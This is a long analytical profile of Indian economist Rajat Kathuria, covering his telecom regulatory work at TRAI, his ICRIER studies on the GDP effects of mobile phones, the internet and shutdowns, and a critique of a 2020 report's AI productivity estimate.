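# Rajat Kathuria: an economist's career at India's telecom regulator, ICRIER and Shiv Nadar University

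## Training in economics and the telecom regulator, to 2006

Rajat Kathuria is an Indian economist who specializes in regulation and competition policy, especially in telecommunications. From 1998 to 2006 he worked with the independent Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI). He taught for more than twelve years at the International Management Institute, a business school in New Delhi. From September 2012 to March 2021 he directed the Indian Council for Research on International Economic Relations (ICRIER), a think tank in the same city. In April 2021 he became dean of humanities and social sciences at Shiv Nadar University.

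Kathuria took a first degree in economics at St Stephen's College in Delhi, a master's at the Delhi School of Economics and a PhD at the University of Maryland, College Park, according to *Dr. Rajat Kathuria*, a profile on the website of ICRIER, his former think tank. The Shiv Nadar Foundation's profile, *Rajat Kathuria*, adds that he taught undergraduate economics at Maryland and worked as a World Bank consultant in Washington. His profiles don't give the year, field or title of his doctorate, or the dates of his World Bank work.

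### The market before TRAI

An 1885 Act gave India's central government the sole right to run telegraphs, and telephones came under the same monopoly. The Department of Telecommunications (DoT) ran the network everywhere except Delhi and Bombay, where the state company MTNL ran it. *A Twenty Year Odyssey* (2017), the official history of the regulator, TRAI, records that the government let private firms into mobile and paging services in 1992 and into fixed lines with the National Telecom Policy of 1994.

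The state needed money to meet the targets of its 1994 policy, which promised a telephone on demand by 1997. In *Telecom Policy Reform in India*, Singh, Soni and Kathuria (about 2000) put the extra resources required at Rs 230 billion. India missed the target, and in 1998 it had 2.2 telephones per 100 people, against a world average of 14.26. The three criticised the policy for assuming that a strong state operator would continue to provide most of the service, and for leaving serious gaps on regulation. Kathuria co-wrote the paper during his time with TRAI, but it carries a notice that TRAI is not responsible for its views.

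Kathuria was blunter in a December 2024 interview with the journalist Puja Mehra, published by The Core as *India's Telecom Reforms Story with Dr. Rajat Kathuria* (2024). The transcript is machine-generated, and several of its dates conflict with TRAI's records. As he remembers it, foreign companies felt they had to be in the Indian market. They bid whatever would win a licence and expected to renegotiate with the government if they couldn't pay. One Indian company, HFCL, bid for nine licence areas and, in his recollection, ended up with two. DoT, meanwhile, made telecom policy, ran the largest network and regulated the firms competing with it.

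### A cheap phone and an expensive call

Official price ceilings for mobile service made those licence fees even harder to pay. Operators could charge a subscriber at most Rs 156 a month, plus Rs 16.80 a minute for calls at peak times and Rs 8.40 or Rs 4.20 at other hours. Kathuria quotes these figures from memory and says the same ceilings covered incoming calls. TRAI's *The Telecommunication Tariff Order 1999* (1999) confirms both points. He says DoT took the prices from one winning bidder's document and applied them to the whole industry.

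A subscriber who spent 100 peak minutes a month making or receiving calls paid Rs 1,680 for airtime (100 × Rs 16.80) and Rs 156 in rental, a total of Rs 1,836. One who never used the phone paid only the rental. Economists call a fixed fee combined with a price per minute a two-part tariff. The fee governs how many people join, and the price per minute governs how much they talk. Because joining was cheap and talking was very expensive, people bought a phone as a status symbol (Kathuria compares it to a Mont Blanc pen) and kept their calls short.

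The licence fee, however, did not vary with traffic, and with the rental capped at Rs 156, an operator had to earn most of the fee from airtime. Operators partly avoided the cap by selling plans with a higher fixed fee and some free minutes, but TRAI thought that probably only moderate and heavy users took them. Many operators complained that some of the remaining light users cost more to serve than they paid.

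TRAI's 1999 order raised the standard rental to Rs 600 and cut peak airtime to Rs 6 a minute. The bill for 100 peak minutes fell to Rs 1,200. Customers who used less than about 41 minutes a month paid more than before, while heavier users paid less. Mobile companies protested that airtime was their main income and that Rs 6 was too low.

TRAI had based the rental on capital expenses and half the licence fee, and the airtime charge on operating expenses and the other half. It could do this only for the big cities. In the other licence areas, known as circles, companies had overbid in 1995, promising such large fees that the same method still gave unacceptably high prices four years later, so TRAI left the circle data out.

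### Kathuria's work at the regulator

TRAI was established on 20 February 1997 under an Act of that year, though the interview transcript gives the month as November. Kathuria remembers an office without furniture, where visitors sat on computer and printer boxes. Government departments lent TRAI its first officials, initially for two years at a time.

The main source on Kathuria's regulatory work is *Rajat Kathuria*, a profile published by ITIF, a Washington think tank. According to the profile, he worked at the telecom regulator from 1998 to 2006, where he did economic analysis of tariffs, tariff rebalancing, interconnection charges and licensing, along with some market research and questionnaire work. The profile also says he wrote several consultation papers that became the basis of tariff and interconnection orders.

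Such papers mattered at TRAI. The 1999 tariff order followed two of them, one on principles and one, dated 9 September 1998, with actual prices. TRAI took written comments and held open meetings around the country before it issued the order. But the profile does not name the papers Kathuria wrote or give his job title. Harsha Vardhana Singh, his co-author on the policy paper, signed the 1999 order as TRAI's economic adviser, and the Authority's chairman and members made the decisions in it. The orders show what kind of problem Kathuria worked on, but not which parts of the answer were his.

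### Rebalancing

Fixed-line customers paid by the unit, or "metered call". A local call used one unit every three minutes, and a long-distance call used units much faster. Before 1999 the most expensive domestic call cost 90 times as much as a three-minute local call, compared with 10 times in Britain. DoT used its profit on long-distance and international calls to keep rentals and local charges low, which economists call a cross-subsidy.

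A monopoly can use inflated long-distance and international charges to fund cheap local service indefinitely. Once rivals may enter, they go after the customers who pay those charges. In India these customers were few, as TRAI found that 2.7 per cent of subscribers brought in 46 per cent of call revenue. Losing them would have meant losing the money that kept local service cheap. Rebalancing meant moving each price towards its cost before that happened, by cutting long-distance and international charges and raising rentals.

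TRAI spread the change over three years. At Re 1 a unit, a one-minute peak call over more than 1,000 kilometres was to cost Rs 25 in the first year and Rs 18 in the third. Monthly rentals in the largest cities rose from Rs 190 to Rs 250, with further rises for heavier users. The monthly bill for a big-city subscriber who used 500 units in two months and made no long-distance calls would rise from Rs 330 to Rs 440, while the bill for one who used 5,000 units would fall from Rs 3,305 to Rs 3,090. On the cheapest rural lines, a customer using 250 units would pay Rs 110 a month instead of Rs 50.

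So poorer and lighter users paid more under the change, at least on paper. TRAI replied that each unit now bought more, because calls of up to 50 kilometres would count as local. A call of just under three minutes to a town 40 kilometres away had used five units and would now use one. TRAI also froze rentals for three years for the roughly 70 per cent of subscribers who used no more than 500 units a month. These points are fair for villagers who often rang the nearest town, but less so for those who didn't.

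DoT objected that it would lose revenue. Its representative told a parliamentary committee that if a price halves, demand must double to keep revenue the same, and that demand might rise by only 10 to 25 per cent. In the estimates it gave TRAI, DoT assumed no rise at all and expected to lose Rs 725 crore in the first year (a crore is ten million) and Rs 4,494 crore in the third, excluding leased lines. TRAI used the 10 to 25 per cent rise that DoT had conceded to the committee, and estimated a gain of Rs 233 crore in the first year and a loss of Rs 1,890 crore in the third.

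TRAI expected cheaper calls to reduce long-distance and international revenue by about Rs 1,900 crore in the first year, even with 10 per cent more traffic. Higher rentals, worth Rs 1,432 crore, would offset most of this. Both TRAI and DoT forecast a loss by the third year but disagreed about its size. TRAI also argued that DoT needed less money than it said, because DoT had planned on Rs 43,000 of revenue for each new line but had spent only about Rs 33,000 a line in 1996–97.

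TRAI's *Telecommunication Tariff (First Amendment) Order 1999* (1999) delayed the start of the changes from April to May, and its *Ninth Amendment* (2000) delayed the second round from April to October 2000.

### Interconnection and who pays for a call

A new phone company is of little use unless its customers can call people on the old one. When a mobile subscriber calls a DoT fixed line, the mobile company bills the subscriber and pays DoT an interconnection charge for completing the call. If DoT can set this charge freely, it can make every such call unprofitable for its rival. Kathuria says DoT did this, and calls it a "dirty trick". Until 1999, even two private networks in the same area had to connect to each other through DoT.

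Singh and colleagues set out the rules TRAI wanted for interconnection charges. The charge should equal the additional cost that the other company's calls cause. A company should pay only for the parts of the network it uses, on terms no worse than the owner gives its own operations, and every company that completes calls should be able to charge for doing so. TRAI issued its first regulation on these charges on 28 May 1999, according to a judgment on the legal database Indian Kanoon.

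TRAI's hardest fight was over payments that also had to be made in the other direction, for calls from fixed lines to mobiles. Mobile subscribers paid for incoming calls, and many avoided the expense by not sharing their numbers. Under "calling party pays", the caller would pay for the whole call, and the caller's company would pass part of that payment to the mobile network.

TRAI's *The Telecommunication Tariff (Fifth Amendment) Order 1999* (1999) was to take effect on 1 November 1999. A one-minute local call from a fixed line to a mobile would cost Rs 3 at Re 1 a unit, against Re 1 for up to three minutes to another fixed line. The order also cut mobile tariffs. The successive tariffs for a big-city subscriber with 50 peak minutes of outgoing calls and 50 of incoming, excluding the fixed network's charges for carrying calls, are as follows:

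| Tariff | Monthly rental | Peak airtime per minute | Incoming calls | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceilings before 1999 | Rs 156 | Rs 16.80 | Charged | Rs 1,836 |
| TRAI's standard package, March 1999 | Rs 600 | Rs 6 | Charged | Rs 1,200 |
| Calling-party-pays order, September 1999 | Rs 475 | Rs 4 | Free | Rs 675 |

Part of the last reduction came from a change in licence fees. The New Telecom Policy of March 1999 replaced fixed fees with a one-time entry fee and a percentage of revenue, and existing operators later moved to the new terms. An operator with few calls now owed little, so the government shared the risk that the bidders of 1995 had taken on alone. In theory, a revenue share has the drawback of working like a tax on every minute sold, unlike a fixed fee. TRAI reasoned that the companies' costs had fallen and that customers should get some of the benefit at once, although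 the terms were still provisional.

Mobile and fixed-line companies both objected to the proposed split of calling-party-pays revenue. TRAI had first suggested a price of Rs 3.90 a minute, with 85 per cent going to the mobile network. Mobile companies wanted more, and fixed-line companies wanted to keep 40 to 50 per cent. Mobile companies considered a later proposal of 60 paise a minute for the mobile network extremely low, while fixed-line companies considered it too high.

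### The end of the first TRAI

Kathuria describes calling party pays as the last straw for the first TRAI. The transcript is muddled here and has him saying that the network completing the call would get no revenue, but TRAI's order provided for a payment to that network. He is clear that DoT held that TRAI could direct private companies but not the government, and that it challenged TRAI's decisions in the High Court one after another. The November start date passed, and Singh and colleagues, whose paper includes figures for December 1999, still listed calling party pays as a future change.

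The other major dispute was over MTNL, which wanted to sell mobile service. TRAI said MTNL had no licence. By Kathuria's account, MTNL replied that it already ran radio telephones in official cars and that its permission for those was enough. He tells this as a joke at MTNL's expense, but the policy of March 1999 soon gave the company a stronger claim by expressly allowing DoT and MTNL to become the third mobile operator in any area.

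The state operators also had a more serious argument. DoT officials told Kathuria that the government had given them the job of serving the country and that private firms were there for the places DoT couldn't reach. The obligation was real, although Kathuria treats the argument as a monopolist's defence of its market. Bruce and Macmillan (2003) pointed out in *India Mini-Case Study 2003*, a study for the International Telecommunication Union, that government policy required fixed-line companies to offer subsidised rentals, local calls below cost and a number of free calls to every subscriber. DoT said its surplus, about Rs 7,000 crore in 1997–98, wasn't really a surplus because it put all of it back into the network. Any money that TRAI moved to mobile companies came out of those funds.

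The 1997 Act did not make clear what power TRAI had over the government's own operator, and it had TRAI both make rules and judge disputes about them. An ordinance in force from 24 January 2000 dissolved the original TRAI and divided its work between two bodies (Kathuria dates the dissolution to 1999), and the TRAI (Amendment) Act of 2000 made this division permanent. A new TRAI kept responsibility for tariffs, interconnection and advising the government, which now had to seek its recommendation before licensing new operators. A separate Telecom Disputes Settlement and Appellate Tribunal took over the disputes. The first chairman of TRAI, Justice S. S. Sodhi, lost his post when the original body was dissolved.

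Kathuria recalls the minister Arun Jaitley defending the change by saying that Caesar should not judge Caesar. He thinks the decision was defensible but notes that regulators in some other countries do both jobs. The tribunal, known as TDSAT, could not make the parties agree. In January 2001 private fixed-line companies were already protesting about new rates from BSNL, the state company that had taken over DoT's network, and TDSAT had to hear a case on what they should pay BSNL to carry calls.

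### Calling party pays arrives

In January 2003 TRAI's *The Telecommunication Tariff (Twenty Fourth Amendment) Order 2003* replaced the 1999 price schedules for fixed and mobile service, and a companion regulation set new interconnection charges. These took effect on 1 May 2003 and introduced calling party pays, three and a half years after the start date set in TRAI's first order.

The new charges also showed how much rebalancing remained. Rentals and local calls were still priced below cost, and competition had cut long-distance prices by more than half, so long-distance calls could no longer subsidise them. TRAI replaced the old cross-subsidy with an explicit one, an "access deficit charge" on each minute that started or ended on a fixed line. Bruce and Macmillan pointed out that as callers moved to mobiles, the same deficit would have to be recovered from fewer fixed-line minutes, so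 the charge per minute would have to rise and more callers would leave. They suggested letting fixed-line companies raise their prices instead. TRAI had already allowed the companies to raise business rentals, but none had done so, perhaps for fear of losing their best customers to mobile.

By then the line between fixed and mobile service was in dispute. The government had allowed fixed-line companies to offer wireless phones that worked within a local calling area. Mobile companies, which had paid far higher licence fees, called this back-door entry. They appeared to have lost the dispute by August 2003, a month after TRAI began consulting on a single licence for both services. Pradip Baijal became TRAI's chairman that year. He recalled in *Pradip Baijal, Former Chairman, Telecom Regulatory Authority of India* that nearly every operator was losing money and the whole sector was tied up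 in litigation.

Kathuria credits the calling party pays rule with a huge rise in mobile use after 2003. The reasoning is sound, since a phone that costs nothing to answer is worth more to its owner, but the market was already growing quickly. India had about 1.5 million mobile subscribers in December 1999 and about 16 million in September 2003, four months after the rule took effect. Lower tariffs, revenue-share licences and additional operators all preceded the rule.

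## Teaching at IMI and directing ICRIER, to 2021

Kathuria taught managerial economics and international trade at the International Management Institute (IMI). He taught there for at least twelve years, but his profiles give no starting date. If all those years came before he took over ICRIER in September 2012, he must have begun by 2000, while he was still working with TRAI. But according to ITIF's profile, he was on leave from IMI while he directed ICRIER, and if the twelve years include some of that leave, he may have begun later.

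His connection with ICRIER predates his directorship. *India: The Impact of Mobile Phones* (Kumar, Kathuria and colleagues, 2009) describes him as a professor at both ICRIER and IMI, and lists a working paper on trade in telecommunications services that he wrote for ICRIER in 2004. He also worked with LIRNEasia, a Sri Lankan think tank on telecom policy. LIRNEasia's *ICRIER Archives* has a notice of his paper on the effects of cheaper leased lines, the dedicated connections that businesses rent from phone companies.

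### ICRIER and its director

ICRIER is a non-profit society, founded in August 1981, that researches economic policy. Income from its endowment fund pays for research it chooses itself, and it receives grants from the Indian government and multilateral institutions, according to FARM-D's *Indian Council for Research on International Economic Relations*. ICRIER also does research at cost for ministries, international organisations and foundations. In September 2019, for example, the Ford Foundation approved $150,000 for three years' work on land management. Companies and industry bodies have paid for other studies, including some of Kathuria's.

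ICRIER's director is also its chief executive. A search committee of the board chose Parthasarathi Shome for the post in 2010, according to ICRIER's *Annual Report 2009 2010*. Shome served from January 2011 to August 2012, and Kathuria succeeded him in September 2012, according to ICRIER's *Chairpersons & Directors*.

Kathuria continued his own research as director. In April 2014 he began *The Story of Indian Telecom*, a project on the industry's growth and troubles, with ICRIER's own funds. Over the next five years his research moved from phone networks to apps, internet shutdowns and, in November 2019, the flow of data across borders.

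He also sat on the State Bank of India's research advisory council and on several government committees that his profiles do not name. The Portobello Bookshop lists him as an independent director of the Microfinance Institutions Network, an association of small-loan companies. He and Prateek Kukreja, a research associate at ICRIER, edited *20 Years of G20*, a book on the group of large economies.

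In March 2021 ICRIER announced that Deepak Mishra of the World Bank would succeed Kathuria. Both had studied at the Delhi School of Economics and the University of Maryland. Indian Mandarins (2021) reported that Mishra would arrive in mid-April as director designate and take over fully on 1 July, while Kathuria would stay on as a senior visiting professor.

### Mobile phones and growth

Kathuria led the 2009 study of mobile phones, and Vodafone, then India's third-largest mobile operator, paid for it. He wrote the statistical chapter with Mahesh Uppal, a telecom consultant, and Mamta, a researcher at ICRIER. They wanted to know whether more mobile phones made an Indian state's economy grow.

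There is good reason to think mobile phones could contribute to growth. Robert Jensen, an economist cited in the study, found that fishermen in Kerala used mobiles to compare prices before deciding where to land their catch. As a result, less fish went to waste and prices in different markets moved closer together. Kathuria and his co-authors added that phones can do little about bad roads, scarce capital or poor schooling, which also hold back growth.

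Their data covered 19 states from 2000 to 2008. For each state and year they had total output, investment, the number of students in higher education, and mobile subscriptions per 100 people (the penetration rate). Their main equation, with every variable in logarithms, came out as:

log output = state constant + 0.054 × log investment + 0.024 × log students + 0.120 × log mobile penetration

The constant allows for anything about a state that stays the same over time. The 0.12 is an elasticity, meaning that a 1 per cent rise in penetration goes with a 0.12 per cent rise in output. If penetration rises by 10 per cent, say from 20 phones per 100 people to 22, output is about 1.2 per cent higher.

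The technical annex gives the result in this form. The study's summary instead describes states growing 1.2 percentage points faster every year, and Vodafone's *Report Shows Phones bring Higher, Inclusive Economic Growth* (2009) publicised that version. A state that grows at 8.2 per cent a year instead of 7 has about 12 per cent more output after ten years, not 1.2 per cent.

The study's main example adds to the confusion. Kathuria and his co-authors wrote that Bihar would grow about 4 per cent faster if it had Punjab's penetration rate. In September 2008, Bihar had 12 mobiles per 100 people and Punjab had 45, a gap of 33. Multiplying 3.3 by 1.2 gives about 4, so they seem to have read "10 per cent" as ten more phones per 100 people. Their equation instead implies a one-time increase of 17 per cent in Bihar's output rather than a faster rate of growth, because Punjab had 3.7 times Bihar's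 penetration and 3.7 to the power 0.12 is 1.17.

### Which way the cause runs

Mobile penetration was higher in richer Indian states. In 2008 its correlation with income per person was 0.87, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. In a simple comparison of states, some of the effects of higher income would therefore appear to be effects of phones.

Kathuria and his co-authors knew this and adapted a method that the economists Lars-Hendrik Röller and Leonard Waverman had developed for fixed lines. They added a demand equation, in which penetration depends on income and prices, and a supply equation, in which growth in penetration depends on the price of mobile service and the size of the state. They then estimated all three equations together. In the demand equation, a state with 10 per cent more income per person had roughly 25 per cent more phones, which confirmed that income drives phone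 ownership.

This method needs "instruments" to separate the two directions of cause. An instrument is a variable that shifts phone ownership but has no other connection with output. One of the instruments was the state's output of manufacturing and services. That is most of the output the study was meant to explain, so it can't be an outside influence on that output.

The main equation also has a constant for each state but none for each year. Phone ownership and output both rose across India in this period, and the output figures were not adjusted for inflation. In an equation of this kind, growth that had other causes can easily appear to be an effect of phones. Penetration rose by an average of 92 per cent a year, which at an elasticity of 0.12 would by itself raise output by about 8 per cent a year. Output per person actually grew by about 7 per cent. Taken literally, the estimate leaves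 no growth for investment, education or the economic reforms of the period to explain.

The three acknowledged part of the problem, warning that they might be overestimating the effect because mobile use had grown so fast from nothing. They also lacked proper state investment figures, so they used a list of projects, some of which companies had only announced or proposed.

They also reported a "critical mass", a penetration rate of about 25 per cent above which phones do more for growth because there are more people to call. They based this on an elasticity of 0.13 in the eight states above that rate and 0.10 in the eleven below it. But 25 per cent was simply the median in 2008, and they had too little data to test several thresholds. The results would look much the same if the effect rose gradually.

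### From phones to the internet

In January 2012, eight months before he became director, Kathuria and Mansi Kedia Jaju of ICRIER presented a similar study of the internet. The Internet and Mobile Association of India, an industry body, and the government's Department of Information Technology sponsored it. *India: The Impact of Internet* (Kathuria and Jaju, 2012) again used 19 states, with 189 observations, and related output to investment, labour and internet subscribers. It found that having 10 per cent more subscribers was associated with 1.08 per cent more output, or 2.36 per cent in the richer states. As in 2009, the slides describe this as faster growth, while the summary in ICRIER's *India: The Impact of Internet* describes it as an increase in state GDP.

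The estimate looks high for the number of subscribers, though ICRIER called it "assuredly conservative" because too few Indians were online for network effects to show. India had about one internet subscriber per 100 people in March 2008, so a 10 per cent rise meant one more subscriber per 1,000 people. Average income in 2007 was about $950, so 1,000 people together earned about $950,000 a year, and 1.08 per cent of that is more than $10,000. One connection may serve a whole office or cyber café, but it is hard to believe that each new one added over ten times the average income. It is more likely that subscriber numbers were rising in places that were growing anyway.

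The study's 17 case studies are easier to check. In Chhattisgarh, computerising the supply of subsidised food saved the state an estimated Rs 180 million a year by reducing corruption. The system cost Rs 50 million to set up and Rs 90 million a year to run. Spreading the set-up cost over three years, Kathuria and Jaju put the savings at 1.69 times the cost. Such a case shows how the internet can save money, but not how much it adds to a state's output.

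ICRIER returned to the question with support from the British Foreign Office, and Kathuria opened the seminar that presented the results in March 2016. ICRIER's *The Value of an Open Internet for India* valued the internet in two ways. The first was to add up what India spent on it in 2011–12:

| Spending on the internet, 2011–12 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Households | 8.4 |
| Investment | 16.1 |
| Government | 6.0 |
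| Net exports | 10 (low) or 56.6 (high) |
| Total | 40.5 (low) or 87.1 (high) |

The high figure for net exports counts all of India's trade in computer and telecom goods and services, while the low one counts only the part that industry experts thought would disappear if the internet shut down.

The second method was another regression on 19 states, for 2001 to 2014, which gave an elasticity of 0.24. Subscribers rose by 16 per cent in 2011–12, which by this estimate added 3.8 per cent, or $62.2 billion, to GDP. The researchers subtracted the low spending total from the $62.2 billion and called the remaining $21.7 billion the internet's "spillover" benefits to the rest of the economy.

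That subtraction doesn't work because the spending total covers everything India spent on the internet in a year, while the regression figure is the gain from one year's new subscribers. With the high spending total, the spillover would be minus $25 billion.

The researchers tried to deal with reverse causation by using the number of subscribers two years later as their instrument. This is a poor choice because a state that prospers today will probably have more subscribers in two years, so the instrument still reflects the influence of income that it should remove.

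The team was more cautious about openness, the subject of the study. They found no agreed definition of an open internet and concluded that putting an exact value on it was "nearly impossible".

### Apps and shutdowns

Kathuria, Kedia and two other colleagues switched from counting internet subscriptions to measuring traffic, because subscriptions don't show how much people use the internet. Their study, *Estimating the Value of New Generation Internet Based Applications in India*, used data from 19 Indian states and, separately, from 23 countries. They worked with Broadband India Forum, an industry body, and took their traffic figures from the network equipment company Cisco. According to Governance Now's *India's App Economy* (2017), they found that 10 per cent more internet traffic raised GDP by 3.3 per cent, and 10 per cent more mobile traffic raised it by 1.3 per cent.

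By this estimate, a 17 per cent rise in traffic in 2015–16 added about Rs 7 lakh crore (Rs 7 trillion, or $104 billion) to GDP. The researchers credited at least Rs 1.4 lakh crore of this to messaging, ride-hailing and other apps. They had no direct measure of what apps contributed, so they assumed a share, siliconindia reported.

*The Anatomy of an Internet Blackout* (Kathuria, 2018) used the same reasoning to estimate what India loses when the authorities cut off the internet. It counted 16,315 hours of shutdowns from 2012 to 2017 and put their cost at $3.04 billion. Mobile-only shutdowns accounted for 12,615 of those hours and $2.37 billion of the cost. The Quint reported that the estimate relies on another elasticity, in which 10 per cent more mobile traffic raises GDP per person by 1.6 per cent.

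Jammu and Kashmir was offline for 7,776 hours, far longer than any other state, but Gujarat had the highest cost after only 724 hours offline. A calculation based on lost output will give a larger figure for a richer state, and is a poor measure of how hard life became for people in Kashmir.

If reverse causation makes the elasticity too high, the estimated cost of shutdowns is too high as well. The estimate may also be too high because some people cut off for a day will make their purchases the day after, and because unrest or a curfew would have hurt business even with the internet on. But a shutdown of several months may drive firms away for good, and hourly losses would miss that.

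Officials told the researchers that shutdowns had helped to contain violence, but the researchers found no robust documented evidence that shutdowns affected loss of life or property. According to Human Rights Watch, India had more shutdowns than any other country in every year from 2018 to 2022.

### How large is the effect?

In 2024 Kathuria recalled the effect on GDP as "1.5 or 2.5". The published estimates of what a 10 per cent rise does to output, or output per person, cover a wider range:

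| Study | What rises by 10 per cent | Rise in output |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile phones, 2009 | Mobile penetration | 1.2% |
| Internet, 2012 | Internet subscribers | 1.08% (2.36% in richer states) |
| Open internet, 2016 | Internet subscribers | 2.4% |
| Apps, 2017 | All internet traffic | 3.3% |
| Apps, 2017 | Mobile internet traffic | 1.3% |
| Shutdowns, 2018 | Mobile internet traffic | 1.6% |

The "1.5" he recalled matches a figure for mobile phones that he and Jaju used for comparison in 2012, although the 2009 study had found 1.2. But the "2.5" is close to two internet figures, the 2.36 for richer states and the 2.4 from 2016.

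Later work by others has not narrowed the range. The Institute for Competitiveness, an Indian research body, looked at 18 states from 2004 to 2014 for a study of the mobile operator Jio. Its *Internet Penetration Post* gives a 3.9 per cent increase in GDP per person for 10 per cent more internet penetration, more than three times the 2012 estimate for much the same group of states. Results that vary this much with the years and the method are not a safe basis for a forecast.

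In *Impact of Broadband on the Economy*, his slides for a TRAI meeting in January 2017, Kathuria (2017) acknowledged that many online services have no price, that India lacked data on individual people and firms, and that economists had no accepted way to value the internet. He still concluded that there was "enough evidence" of broadband's benefits to growth. The case studies and Jensen's study of fishermen support him on the direction of the effect, but the state regressions are much weaker evidence of its size.

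### Who paid for the research

Several of the sponsors stood to gain from a high estimate. If phones and the internet greatly increase output, governments have a reason to give operators more spectrum (the radio frequencies they need) and to charge them less. Rajiv Kumar, ICRIER's director at the time, made both arguments in his introduction to the study that Vodafone funded. Kumar was also a member of TRAI, which regulated Vodafone.

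A 2013 opinion piece in Business Standard set out the general worry about Indian think tanks, which is that businesses' interests in policy do not always match the public's, and a think tank is useful only if it is independent and people believe that it is. Vodafone had said in the foreword to the 2009 study that the opinions were those of independent experts with whom it did not always agree.

ICRIER sets out its rules on corporate funding in a disclaimer under the *Privacy Policy* on its website. It refuses company money that requires research outside its own agenda, and it does no research on a sponsor's particular product or service. It also states that accepting funds does not mean endorsing the sponsor's views. These rules would stop a company from buying a favourable report on its own phone plans, but a mobile operator could still pay for a study of whether mobile phones are good for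 growth, since telecom is already on ICRIER's agenda.

The results show no simple link between sponsor and estimate. The British government, which did not sell phones, supported the study that found 2.4 per cent, while the studies sponsored by Vodafone and the internet association found about half as much. The weak instruments and the missing allowance for national trends are enough to explain high estimates without any pressure from a sponsor. Sponsors may have had more influence over which questions ICRIER studied. Vodafone commissioned the mobile study for a series on the social and economic effects of mobile phones, and the internet association and the government department conceived and paid for the 2012 study.

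## The 2020 report on AI and the Indian economy

Kathuria's main work on artificial intelligence is *Implications of AI on the Indian Economy*, which he published with Kedia and Kapilavai at ICRIER in July 2020. Google and NASSCOM, India's software trade association, sponsored it under the same ICRIER funding rules as the earlier internet studies. Amitabh Kant, chief executive of the government's policy think tank NITI Aayog, wrote the foreword. The report became known for its claim that a "unit increase in AI intensity" would return $67.25 billion, or 2.5 per cent of GDP, to the Indian economy. Multiplying the report's own numbers gives about a hundredth of that amount.

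### AI as a general-purpose technology

Kathuria and his co-authors treat AI as a general-purpose technology, one that, like electricity, spreads across the economy, keeps improving and makes other inventions possible. They find all three features in AI, but concede that no formal test exists and that whether AI qualifies will be clear only in hindsight.

This view determined where they looked for AI's effect. Economists divide growth into three parts:

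growth of output = growth of total factor productivity + contribution of extra capital + contribution of extra labour

Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the growth in output that remains after counting the contributions of labour and capital. If output grows by 7 per cent, and additional machines and workers account for 6 percentage points of that, TFP has grown by 1 per cent. The consultancy Accenture had modelled AI as a new input alongside labour and capital. Kathuria and his co-authors preferred to model its effect through TFP, and gave Ford's assembly line as an example. The assembly line's benefit came from a better way of organising production, which would not show up in a count of machines and workers. They expected AI to work in the same way.

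The drawback is that TFP also reflects better management, new roads and errors in the data. The theory also predicts that productivity gains will be delayed, because companies adopting a new technology must first pay to train staff and reorganise their work. A study of AI's early years should therefore find little gain in productivity.

### What the regression compares

The data cover 1,553 manufacturing and service firms from 2007–08 to 2016–17. Nobody had recorded what these firms spent on AI, so the researchers used investment in software, databases and computer machinery instead. They called the ratio of this investment to sales AI intensity. A firm with sales of Rs 100 crore and such investment of Rs 3 crore has an AI intensity of 0.03, close to the sample average of 0.029.

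Much of that software was surely not AI, since the measure counts an accounting package the same way as a machine-learning system. The researchers call it "perhaps the best proxy" because AI needs similar infrastructure and skills. This is a fair reason to think heavy software users will adopt AI sooner, but the regression still estimates the effect of business software.

Leaving out the controls for firm size, technology fees, advertising, industry and year, the result was:

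TFP growth = constant + 0.0005 × AI intensity

The TFP growth figures come from the Reserve Bank of India, which calculates them for whole industries. Every chemical company in the sample therefore has the same TFP growth in a given year, however much software it bought. At most, the regression shows that firms spent more on software, relative to sales, when TFP in their industry was growing unusually fast. It can't show that investing in software made a firm more productive than its rivals.

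This also makes the evidence weaker than the number of firms suggests. The 26 industries and ten years give at most 260 different values of TFP growth for as many as 15,530 yearly observations of firms. The coefficient has a t value of 2.34, modestly above the usual threshold of about 2 for statistical significance. Unless the calculation accounted for firms sharing the same industry figure, it overstates the certainty of the result.

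A few extreme observations can also have a large influence on a coefficient, and one firm's software investment was 110 times its sales for the year. The researchers used fixed effects, which remove differences that stay the same over time but not things that change, such as a new management team or a surge in demand. Their statement that fixed effects "eliminate any unobserved heterogeneity" is therefore too strong.

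### From 0.05 per cent to $67.25 billion

Average TFP growth in the data is 0.005, or 0.5 per cent a year. On the same scale, the coefficient of 0.0005 means that one more unit of AI intensity raises TFP growth by 0.05 percentage points, from 0.5 to 0.55 per cent. The main text also gives the effect as 0.05 per cent.

To turn this into money, Kathuria and his co-authors ran a second regression, from which they concluded that half of any rise in TFP growth passes into output growth. They then applied the result to India's GDP in 2017–18, which was $2,690 billion. The report contains three versions of the effect, and they give very different answers:

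| Effect of one unit on TFP growth | After halving | Gain on GDP of $2,690 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 (0.05%), in the main text and the table of results | 0.025% | $0.67 billion |
| 0.01 (1%), in the footnote explaining the calculation | 0.5% | $13.45 billion |
| 0.05 (5%), needed for the headline | 2.5% | $67.25 billion |

Entering 0.05 per cent as 0.05, which is 5 per cent, produces exactly the headline figure. This mistake is the most likely explanation, although the footnote's 0.01 matches neither that figure nor the regression.

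The halving is also questionable, because in standard growth accounting an extra percentage point of TFP growth adds a full point to output growth if labour and capital stay the same. Without the halving, the gain would be $1.35 billion, still only a fiftieth of the headline figure.

The error could have been caught before the July version of the report. The figure had already appeared in March 2020, in Business Insider India's *One unit of AI intensity can add $67.25 billion*. NASSCOM told the site that the report had come out prematurely and that a revised version would follow, but the July version kept the figure. ICRIER's page for the report carried no correction in June 2026.

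The nearest thing to a reply is a conference paper co-written by one of the 2020 report's co-authors. In *Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Indian Economy*, Kedia and Sekhani (2021) repeated the 0.05 per cent estimate and described the 2020 results as "relatively low impacts". They ran a similar regression on 311 large listed firms for 2010 to 2020 and found an effect of 0.3 per cent, about six times as large. They gave no dollar figure, but the effect would come to about $4 billion using the 2020 calculation. They advised readers to treat their estimates as an order of magnitude.

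### The size of a unit

A one-unit rise in AI intensity means a firm increases its yearly software investment by an amount equal to its sales. The average firm would go from spending 3 per cent of its sales on software to 103 per cent. No manufacturer in the sample had an intensity above 1, though some firms in finance, business services and trade did.

The dollar figure applies this change to the whole economy. Total sales are larger than GDP because they include everything that firms sell to one another, so the extra software would cost more than India's GDP of $2,690 billion each year. Even if the headline estimate were right, the gain would be 2.5 per cent of GDP.

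Kathuria and his co-authors also used a seemingly more practical example, the Rs 7,000 crore (roughly $1 billion) that the finance ministry had approved for an AI programme. They expected this to produce "an approximate 1.3 times increase in AI intensity", worth $85.77 billion, or 3.2 per cent of GDP.

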